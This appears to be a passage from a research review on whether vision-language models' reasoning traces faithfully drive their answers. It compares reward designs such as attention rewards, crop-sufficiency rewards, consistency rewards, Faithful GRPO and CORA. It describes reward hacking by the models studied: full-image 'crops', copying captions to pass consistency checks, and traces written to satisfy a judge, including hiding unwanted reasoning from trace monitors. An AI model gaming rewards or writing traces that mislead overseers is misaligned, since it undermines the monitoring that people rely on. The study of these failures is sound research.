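where $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t$ are the probabilities with the original and masked pictures. Positions with a high $D_t$ count as vision-dependent. This partly answers the objection to attention weights, because it finds these positions by changing the picture and measuring the effect.

A correct response earns an extra reward if its average attention to the picture at vision-dependent positions is more than twice that at other positions. The method computes separate advantages for accuracy and attention and adds them:

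$$\hat A = \hat A_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{attn}}\, \hat A_{\text{attn}} .$$

The attention weight $\lambda_{\text{attn}}$ is 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 3-billion one. Because the reward depends on a ratio, a model can earn it without attending more to the image at any position. For example, a response with 10% attention at vision-dependent positions and 6% elsewhere misses the threshold, but reducing the 6% to 4% is enough to pass. The paper does not report attention after training, so it is unclear whether the models learned to do this.

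On seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO and 49.5% for VPPO on the same data. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9%, compared with 39.6% and 40.8%. In an ablation of the larger model's 3.4-point gain over GRPO, ordinary supervised training on the first-stage examples added 0.7 points, the focus token and its loss added 0.6, and the attention reward added 2.1.

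Stronger attention training helped only up to a point. The researchers tested the smaller model on DynaMath, which has ten visual variants of each problem, and divided the share of problems it got right in all ten by its average accuracy. For both kinds of attention training, this ratio peaked at moderate weights and fell below its level without such training at the highest weights tested.

They also examined whether models used the visual information they extracted. Gemini 3 Flash listed the key visual facts for each of the 788 picture-based problems, then judged whether each response stated those facts correctly and used them in its solution. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

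| Model | Facts stated correctly | Share of those used | Facts stated and used | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before finetuning | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 401 | 26.5% |
| Same model after VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 382 | 41.9% |
| Same model after attention training | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 325 | 45.1% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 526 | 41.4% |
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 597 | 41.8% |

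The paper emphasises that the attention-trained model used a larger share of the facts it stated. But it also stated fewer facts, so the overall share it both stated and used was no higher than before training. Its large accuracy gain must have come from something this measure does not capture, such as better calculations or more readable answers. The longest traces contained the most correct visual facts but left about half of them unused, which is a different problem from misreading the picture.

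### Models that zoom in while they reason

DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner can zoom in on part of the image. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and a program crops that region, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input as new visual tokens. The trace then alternates between text and crops. This gives the model new visual information during its reasoning, much like visual replay, except that the model selects the region.

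*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tests whether the final answer depends on these crops. Let $T$ be the text of the trace, $V$ the crops and $A$ the accuracy of the answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Using $do(\cdot)$ to mark the part that the experimenter replaces, the textual and visual effects are

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(T), V] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid T, V], \qquad \text{VE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(V), T] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid V, T].$$

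A textual effect of −10 points means that changing the text while keeping the crops lowers accuracy by ten points. These effects don't measure how many answers changed, because an answer that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right.

The researchers changed the text by having GPT-4o insert a mistake that supported a wrong option. They also replaced each crop with a region that overlapped little with the original. They used V\*, which asks about small objects in large pictures, and HR-Bench, which has 4K and 8K pictures.

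| Model | What changed | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes | crops | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | crops | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

All the textual effects in the table are statistically significant, and none of the visual effects are. On V\*, the visual effects amount to a net loss of two correct answers for DeepEyes and three for Pixel-Reasoner. Filling the crops with random noise gave similarly small changes.

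### The full picture as an alternative source

The experiment supports a claim about the crops, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that these models largely ignore visual evidence. The full image stayed in the model's input throughout, so if it showed the object clearly enough, the model could answer from it and a wrong crop would do little harm.

The paper's results suggest that this often happened. GPT-4o tried to answer each question from the crops alone, and the crops counted as sufficient if it succeeded. Pixel-Reasoner's crops were sufficient for only 41.0% of the V\* questions, but the model answered 87.4% correctly. So on at least 46% of the questions, it answered correctly even though GPT-4o could not do so from the crops. Human annotators found nearly the same rate of sufficient crops, 43.7%, so GPT-4o was probably not just too strict. Pixel-Reasoner may have guessed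 some of these answers, but it most likely got many of them from the full image.

None of the paper's conditions hide or blur the full image after the model has made its crop, which would help measure how much the crops contribute. If accuracy in such a test stayed high with correct crops and fell sharply with wrong ones, that would mean the model can use crops but doesn't normally need them.

The two edits also differ in strength. The altered text supports a particular wrong answer, while a wrong crop usually shows something irrelevant. A crop that shows the object in the wrong colour would be a closer match. If the unchanged text includes a description the model wrote after seeing the original crop, the model can take the answer from that description. The crop then influenced the answer through the text, but the visual effect would not include this influence.

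Even if the model uses the full picture, the crops can still mislead a reader checking the trace, who would assume that the enlarged region is the evidence for the answer. In many Pixel-Reasoner responses, that region does not contain enough information to support an answer.

### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* attributes the poor crops to rewards that encourage a model to use crops regardless of what the crops show. A model can then earn the reward with an arbitrary crop and work out the answer without relying on it.

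To test this, the researchers trained the same warm-started model with different rewards. With a reward for accuracy and format only, its crops were sufficient on 28.8% of V\* questions. With a bonus to encourage cropping, modelled on Pixel-Reasoner's, the rate fell to 7.9%. This supports the diagnosis, but the 28.8% rate shows that crops can be poor even without such a bonus.

Their remedy is to reward crops that are sufficient for the right answer and as small as possible. During training, a larger VLM receives only the crops and tries to answer the question. The sufficiency reward $r_s$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The size reward compares the number of visual tokens in a rollout's crops, $I_v$, with the group average:

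$$r_m = \frac{\bar I_v}{I_v}, \qquad R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m .$$

Suppose three rollouts have sufficient crops of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The average is 200, so $r_m$ is 2, 1 and 0.67, and the bonuses are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. An insufficient crop gets no bonus, however small it is. Unlike the perception reward in VAPO, this bonus does not require a correct final answer, so a model that finds the right region receives it even if it then answers wrongly.

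Without the size reward, the model learned to cheat by "cropping" the entire picture, usually twice. Such crops contain all the evidence but do not show a reader which part matters.

With both rewards, crops were sufficient on 75.9% of V\* questions according to GPT-4o and 71.7% according to human annotators. The new model's accuracy on V\* was 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel-Reasoner and 89.0% for DeepEyes. On HR-Bench 4K, it scored 72.5%, slightly above Pixel-Reasoner but below DeepEyes, which scored 76.3%.

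The model's answers also became more sensitive to the crops. Wrong crops now lowered V\* accuracy by a statistically significant 3.66 points, though the average effects on HR-Bench were not significant. But the textual effect on V\* also grew, to −17.80 points, so the visual effect was still about a fifth as large, the same proportion as for Pixel-Reasoner. The reward made the crops much better evidence for a reader, but the model could still answer most questions without them.

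## What happens when faithfulness is rewarded

If reasoning traces drift because the reward ignores them, the obvious fix is to score the traces too. Several groups tried this in 2026. On 7-billion-parameter models, most attempts made traces and answers agree far more often, with little or no loss of accuracy. It is much less clear whether the models' answers now depend on those traces.

### Credit only for consistent answers

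Zhao and colleagues made the simplest change, which was to give credit for a correct answer only if the reasoning trace matched it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same spatial, counting and geometry questions as before, and used a Qwen3 model to check each rollout for a match. The response whose trace supports "lamp" but whose answer is "box" would no longer earn the full reward.

With this check, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent no longer fell behind accuracy, and on ordinary prompts it was generally higher than before. But the model also tended to rely too heavily on misleading text.

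Training on a mixture of helpful and misleading text had already taught the model to resist false captions, so the researchers combined that mixture with the new reward. Training became unstable, and the model often collapsed into copying.

In one test, the question was what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and the prompt included a false caption with the answer "celery sticks". The model trained on the mixture alone described the scene, mentioned orange, cylindrical items and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The model trained on the mixture with the consistency reward repeated the caption as its entire trace and answered "celery sticks". In another test, the yes-or-no question was whether a woman stood to the right of another person, and the trace began with a false statement that she did. The model added only that the answer was "right", then answered "right" instead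 of "yes" or "no".

### Why the model followed the helpful text

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the consistency reward made copying helpful text the easiest way to earn full credit. They did not test this explanation, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate how it could work.

Half of the added captions and openings support the right answer, so a model that always copies them is right half the time. Full credit is 1 and format alone gets 0.1, so the model's average reward on these prompts is 0.55. The consistency check doesn't change this average, because the model's trace always matches its answer.

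Suppose a model answering from the picture is right 70% of the time, but its trace supports only 70% of those right answers. The check lowers its average reward from 0.73 to 0.54, because only 49% of its responses now get full credit. This makes copying slightly better than answering from the picture instead of clearly worse, although the model's ability to read the picture has not changed.

GRPO can strengthen this effect because it compares rollouts for the same prompt. Copying a helpful caption receives full reward, so training reinforces it whenever another rollout fails. Training discourages copying a misleading caption only if another rollout has both the right answer and a matching trace. A rollout that follows the misleading caption in its trace but answers correctly from the picture now receives no more reward than one that copies the caption and answers incorrectly.

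The researchers conclude that the starting model could not reliably tell valid from invalid reasoning in text. A reward can reinforce that skill only if some rollouts already show it.

They used Qwen3 both to reward the models during training and to evaluate them afterward, so part of the improvement in consistency could come from learning what this judge accepts. The celery response would pass a consistency check easily, since its trace is a single sentence that states the answer.

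### The three scores in Faithful GRPO

Kancheti and colleagues keep the usual reward for format and a correct answer, and also train on their three measures of a trace: consistency, sentence grounding (the share of visual statements that are true) and box location.

During training, Qwen3-VL-30B judges the first two. A program calculates the box score, but only about 20,000 of the 49,000 training questions come with correct boxes.

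The consistency and sentence-grounding scores count only when the answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked whether a lamp or a pillow is closer to the camera, and the correct answer is the pillow. The model could describe the colours of both objects accurately, conclude that the lamp is closer, and answer "lamp". Its trace would be consistent with its answer, and most of its visual statements would be true. If such responses counted, the model could raise both scores by giving wrong answers that are easy to support with this kind of trace. The box score counts whether or not the answer is correct.

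### Weights that respond to missed thresholds

Instead of choosing a fixed weight for each score, the researchers set minimum averages and ask training to maximise the ordinary reward subject to them:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_C] \ge 0.95,\quad \mathbb{E}[R_S] \ge 0.95,\quad \mathbb{E}[R_G] \ge 0.7 .$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for format and accuracy, $R_C$ measures consistency, $R_S$ measures sentence grounding and $R_G$ measures box location. The paper's table of settings gives 0.65 for the last threshold.

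Each score $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$, which starts at 1. After each batch, the program compares the average score $\bar c_k$ with its threshold $\tau_k$ and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k),\ 0,\ 5\big).$$

If 75% of the correct responses in a batch are consistent, the weight on consistency rises by 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01. If all of them are consistent, it falls by 0.0025. At that rate, the weight takes 400 batches to fall from 1 to 0, so it can stay above zero long after the model first meets the threshold. This technique, called dual ascent, comes from constrained optimisation.

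The program then calculates a separate advantage for each score within the group of rollouts and adds them up:

$$\hat A = \hat A_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C \hat A_C + \lambda_S \hat A_S + \lambda_G \hat A_G .$$

Finally, it rescales the totals and uses them in the ordinary GRPO update.

### Adding, multiplying and setting thresholds

Kancheti and colleagues compared this method with two simpler rewards, which put the scores into a single number before GRPO calculates the advantage:

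$$R_{\text{added}} = \tfrac13 R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac13 R_{\text{acc}} R_C + \tfrac13 R_{\text{fmt}} R_G, \qquad R_{\text{multiplied}} = \tfrac12 R_{\text{acc}} R_C + \tfrac12 R_{\text{fmt}} R_G .$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the format is correct. The table shows average results for the 7-billion-parameter model on seven spatial benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
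|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 65.16% | 26.12% |
| Consistency and box scores added | 64.97% | 4.22% |
| Consistency and box scores multiplied | 63.47% | 19.61% |
| Separate advantages, consistency only | 66.16% | 0.54% |
| Separate advantages, all three scores, fixed weights | 66.32% | 1.11% |
| Full method | 67.16% | 1.73% |

Simple addition removed 84% of the inconsistency and lowered accuracy by 0.19 points, or about a dozen of the 6,300 test questions. The paper says that addition "sacrifices accuracy", but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

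The poor result for multiplication, where almost a fifth of responses remained inconsistent, is harder to explain. Under that reward, a correct answer with a contradictory trace earns nothing for being correct. The reward in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues worked much the same way, yet consistency held up there. Because two similar rewards produced such different results, it would be premature to rule out multiplication in general.

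The full method scored 2.2 points higher than simple addition, but the two runs differ in several ways. The simple-addition run leaves out sentence grounding, uses fixed weights and calculates one advantage from the total reward. The table isolates only the effect of adjustable weights, which account for 0.84 points. Adjustable weights also left slightly more inconsistency than fixed weights did, which makes sense because the method pushes less for consistency once 95% of correct responses are consistent.

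More than half of the full method's gain over plain GRPO came from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on two other benchmarks, MMVP and SAT-Real. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model gained about one point on average. The results have no error ranges, and training runs like these can vary considerably with the random seed. The evidence that faithfulness rewards improve accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reduce inconsistency.

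The full method also averaged 3.0 points higher than the original 7-billion-parameter model did when answering directly, without reasoning. Plain GRPO averaged one point higher. But the original model's direct answers were still more accurate than the full method's on three of the seven benchmarks.

### What separate normalisation changes

Five example rollouts for one question show what calculating separate advantages does. Three have the right answer, but one of those answers contradicts its trace. The wrong answers get 0 for consistency. The last three columns show the advantages from adding the scores with a weight of 0.1 on consistency, adding them with equal weights, and normalising each score separately before adding.

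| Rollout | Correct | Consistent | Summed, weight 0.1 | Summed, equal weights | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.88 | +1.12 | +2.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.88 | +1.12 | +2.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.12 | −2.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.12 | −2.04 |

With the small weight on consistency, training still strongly reinforces the contradictory rollout. Separate normalisation gives that rollout an advantage of 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. A simple sum with equal weights also gives it 0, and the last two columns differ only in scale. In this group, the change therefore comes from the larger weight on consistency, not from the separate normalisation.

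When all the rollouts for a question have the same consistency score, that score cancels out whether it is summed with the other rewards or normalised separately, because every rollout's score equals the group average. If all five traces contradict their answers, for example, neither method discourages the contradiction. The paper is therefore mistaken in giving the cancellation in a summed reward as a reason for normalising separately.

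The paper's other reason for normalising the scores separately is sound. The scores vary by different amounts, so one can dominate the sum. Suppose all five rollouts are correct but one gives an answer that contradicts its trace. Only consistency then varies. If the scores are summed before normalisation, dividing by the small spread gives the contradictory rollout an advantage of −2, even if consistency has a weight of only 0.1. With separate normalisation and the same weight, its advantage is −0.2 before the final rescaling. Separate normalisation therefore stops consistency from dominating when every answer is correct, which happens more often late in training.

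### Better grounding, with a weak spot

The full method raised the average share of true visual statements from 72.7% to 86.0%, and the share rose on all seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, which was not the judge used in training, evaluated these results, so the gain does not depend on the training judge.

The weakest case was MindCube, where the share rose from 37.3% to 60.1%, which still leaves two in five visual statements false.

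The overall average of 86.0% is also below the 95% threshold set for training. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the threshold applied to correct answers on training questions and used a different judge. Still, setting a threshold in training does not ensure that a model meets it on new questions.

TreeVGR, a published model trained with rewards for box location, described images much more accurately than plain GRPO, with 81.9% of its visual statements true, but its inconsistency rate was almost the same, at 26.0%. Its training data differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the box rewards, but it shows that good grounding and poor consistency can occur together.

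Repetition may inflate the grounding score. The paper's judge prompt contains conflicting instructions for restated true observations, which are to be marked correct in one place and skipped in another. If the judge counts repetitions, a trace with one true and one false statement scores 50%, but repeating the true one twice more raises its score to 75%. The published examples from the full method contain repetition. In one, the statement that a picture contains three giraffes appears four times. The paper does not report how often traces contain repetition, so the size of any inflation is unknown.

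### A small scorer for consistency

Calling a large judge model for every rollout takes a lot of compute, so Cao and colleagues' method, CORA, instead uses a small text classifier built on ModernBERT. The classifier receives the question, the trace and the statement "The final answer is:" followed by the model's answer. It estimates the probability that the trace supports that statement, and CORA uses this probability as the consistency reward.

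The researchers trained the classifier on most of a set of about 90,000 responses labelled by GPT-5. On the responses held back for testing, its labels matched GPT-5's for 97% of puzzles, 89% of spatial questions and 81% of mathematics problems. It missed about a quarter of the inconsistent mathematics responses.

CORA also normalises the task and consistency rewards separately. The researchers compared this with adding the two rewards before normalising. Each cell below gives accuracy, then inconsistency rate, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

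| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | Rewards summed | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8% / 8.1% | 76.1% / 1.2% | 78.2% / 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% / 15.8% | 14.1% / 10.6% | 17.0% / 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% / 9.9% | 68.1% / 0.5% | 69.3% / 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% / 16.3% | 75.3% / 0.6% | 76.6% / 3.4% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% / 12.5% | 30.8% / 3.3% | 31.8% / 2.5% |
| Unweighted average | 53.2% / 12.5% | 52.9% / 3.2% | 54.6% / 5.6% |

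Summing the rewards removed about three quarters of the inconsistency and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, close to what Kancheti and colleagues found. CORA was more accurate than the summed version on every benchmark but left more inconsistency on average. The researchers attribute this to the summed reward, in which consistency dominates when the answers in a group are equally good, as in the example with five correct rollouts.

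CORA's largest accuracy gain, four points on MathVision, probably has little to do with better reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model trained without CORA did unusually badly there, scoring six points below the 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way. Among responses whose traces matched their answers, accuracy fell slightly with CORA, from 27.2% to 26.4%. The overall gain may have come from the model giving more answers that the program could read.

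The small effect on CVBench may come from the training schedule. In the spatial run, the consistency reward was off for the first 200 steps. Its weight $w$ then started at 0.3, halved every 40 steps, and dropped to zero once it fell below 0.05. But separate normalisation cancels a weight applied to the reward:

$$\frac{w p_i - w\mu}{w\sigma} = \frac{p_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $p_i$ is a rollout's consistency score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If the code follows the paper's formulas, the gradual decay did almost nothing, and the reward was simply on for about 100 steps. Even then, the consistency advantage had only a twentieth of the weight of the task advantage.

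### Where the small scorer failed

CORA worked less well on smaller models. With the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, accuracy on MathVision fell from 15.4% to 11.7%, and inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8%. On PuzzleVQA, the same model's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, but 99.9% of its responses were still inconsistent, so the gain did not come from better agreement between trace and answer.

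For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell from 32.7% to 24.1%, but accuracy also fell by about a point. On MathVista, accuracy rose by almost two points, but inconsistency also rose, from 10.1% to 15.1%.

Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty traces, which leave little for the reward to score. Normalising the consistency reward separately may make this worse. If four traces score 0.01 for consistency and one scores 0.02, all five are almost certainly inconsistent, but the last one gets a consistency advantage of about +2. Training then reinforces a difference that may be only classifier noise.

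The researchers also tried a stronger scorer, replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini in the spatial run. Inconsistency on CVBench fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%, and the share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge affected its scores. Another possible reason is that CORA's formula rewards consistency even when the answer is wrong, which Faithful GRPO avoids by scoring only correct answers.

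### Choosing better traces before reinforcement

Another approach is to train the model on better traces before reinforcement finetuning. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-VL-2B in *Be Faithful When Response*. They first had a VLM write step-by-step traces for questions about charts, diagrams, science and geometry, then kept the traces that led to the right answer.

They then tested whether the steps in each trace mattered by removing one at a time, giving the model the remaining steps with the image and question, and checking whether its answer became wrong. A trace stayed in the dataset only if removing at least one step made the answer wrong and a judge model gave the trace full marks for grounding, causal necessity, lack of contradiction and overall faithfulness. This left 60,000 of about 138,000 examples.

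Unlike a consistency check, this test selects traces by their influence on the answer. But it is easy to pass, because a single changed answer is enough. If removing an irrelevant step changes the answer 5% of the time by chance, a trace of six irrelevant steps has a 26% chance of passing. Passing also shows only that the answer depended on the trace at the time of the test. A model that learns to imitate the trace may still reach its own answers in another way.

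The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.91% | 71.07% |
| Warm start on 20,000 traces | 79.00% | 79.51% |
| Warm start on 40,000 traces | 78.57% | 79.24% |
| Warm start on 60,000 traces | 78.93% | 79.42% |

Almost all of the gain came from the warm start, and reinforcement added less than a point in every case. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same number of unselected traces, so the gain could come from practice on questions similar to those in the tests. Gao and colleagues also claim that the method makes reasoning more faithful, but after reinforcement they report only accuracy and reward curves, which do not measure faithfulness.

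### Checking each step of a driving decision

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies a faithfulness reward to self-driving. Its model receives camera images and writes a description of the scene, a justification for a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre itself, such as keeping to the lane. It then outputs a path for the car.

An annotator first compared the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo, an existing driving model, on 200 scenes. One version had only supervised training, and the other had also had reinforcement finetuning. The reinforcement-finetuned version often predicted a better path, one closer to the human driver's, even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

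The researchers then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether the scene description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Checking only the path against the manoeuvre would miss cases where the two match but the path rests on a false description of the road. The researchers used the critic's scores as a reward in reinforcement finetuning.

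According to the paper, this training improved faithfulness by 18% over training on path error and by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action. Driving performance remained competitive. The gain over the existing method is small, which suggests that checking agreement with the action already captures much of what the critic measures.

The researchers show that if each stage depends only on the one before it, a perfect critic would find every link consistent. They acknowledge that passing all five checks does not prove this dependence, because a model could choose its path directly from the images and still write reasoning that passes. Their definition may also be too strict for other VLMs, since it does not allow a model to look at the image again partway through its reasoning, which can be a good way to catch a mistake.

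### Do the answers follow from the improved traces?

The main objection to all these rewards is that a model could learn to write a trace that fits the answer it was going to give anyway. A judge that reads only the text would not detect this.

Agreement between a model's reasoning trace and its answer cannot by itself show that the trace is faithful. In Cao and colleagues' results on PuzzleVQA, CORA reduced the share of correct but inconsistent responses from 12.9% to 2.9% and raised the share of correct and consistent responses from 62.6% to 73.6%, while accuracy rose by only about a point. The model may have learned to reason its way to answers that it used to reach by a shortcut, or it may have kept the shortcut and learned to write traces that match its answers.

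The studies differ in how well they guard against this objection:

| Study | Scorer for the traces | Judge in evaluation | Causal test after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 | Qwen3-32B | indirect, through misleading text |
| Kancheti and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5.4 | none |
| Cao and colleagues | classifier trained on GPT-5's labels | GPT-5 | none |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, before reinforcement | no faithfulness score | none |

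Only Kancheti and colleagues evaluated consistency with a judge that was not used in training. This makes it less likely that their model learned only to satisfy the judge used in training, but it does not answer the objection. Research on text-only models has also found that training against a judge that scores the reasoning trace can teach a model to hide unwanted reasoning without changing its behaviour.

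The grounding score makes it harder for a model to earn a reward with an empty or invented justification, because the statements have to be true. But a model could still pick true statements that support an answer it reached in another way. Rewards for useful crops and for attention to the image have the same limitation, and so does training on questions that require the image. All three can make the answer depend more on the image without making it depend on the written reasoning.

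The clearest causal test among these studies involves a driving model. Foutter and colleagues used image-editing tools to create rare situations and check whether the model responded to them. For example, if the model says it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, the car should go straight once the tree is removed from the image. Their trained model responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. This is good evidence that the model uses the relevant part of the scene, but the scene could affect the path directly, without going through the written reasoning. Testing the reasoning itself would require changing the written manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right" and seeing whether the car turned.

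The experiments with misleading text hint that rewarding consistency can make answers depend more on text. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained with the consistency reward tended to give wrong answers that matched false statements in the text, which a model that ignored its text would not do. But much of that text came from captions in the prompt, not from the model's own reasoning. A more direct test would take checkpoints from before and after training with a faithfulness reward, replace their reasoning traces with ones that support another option, and compare how often the answers change.
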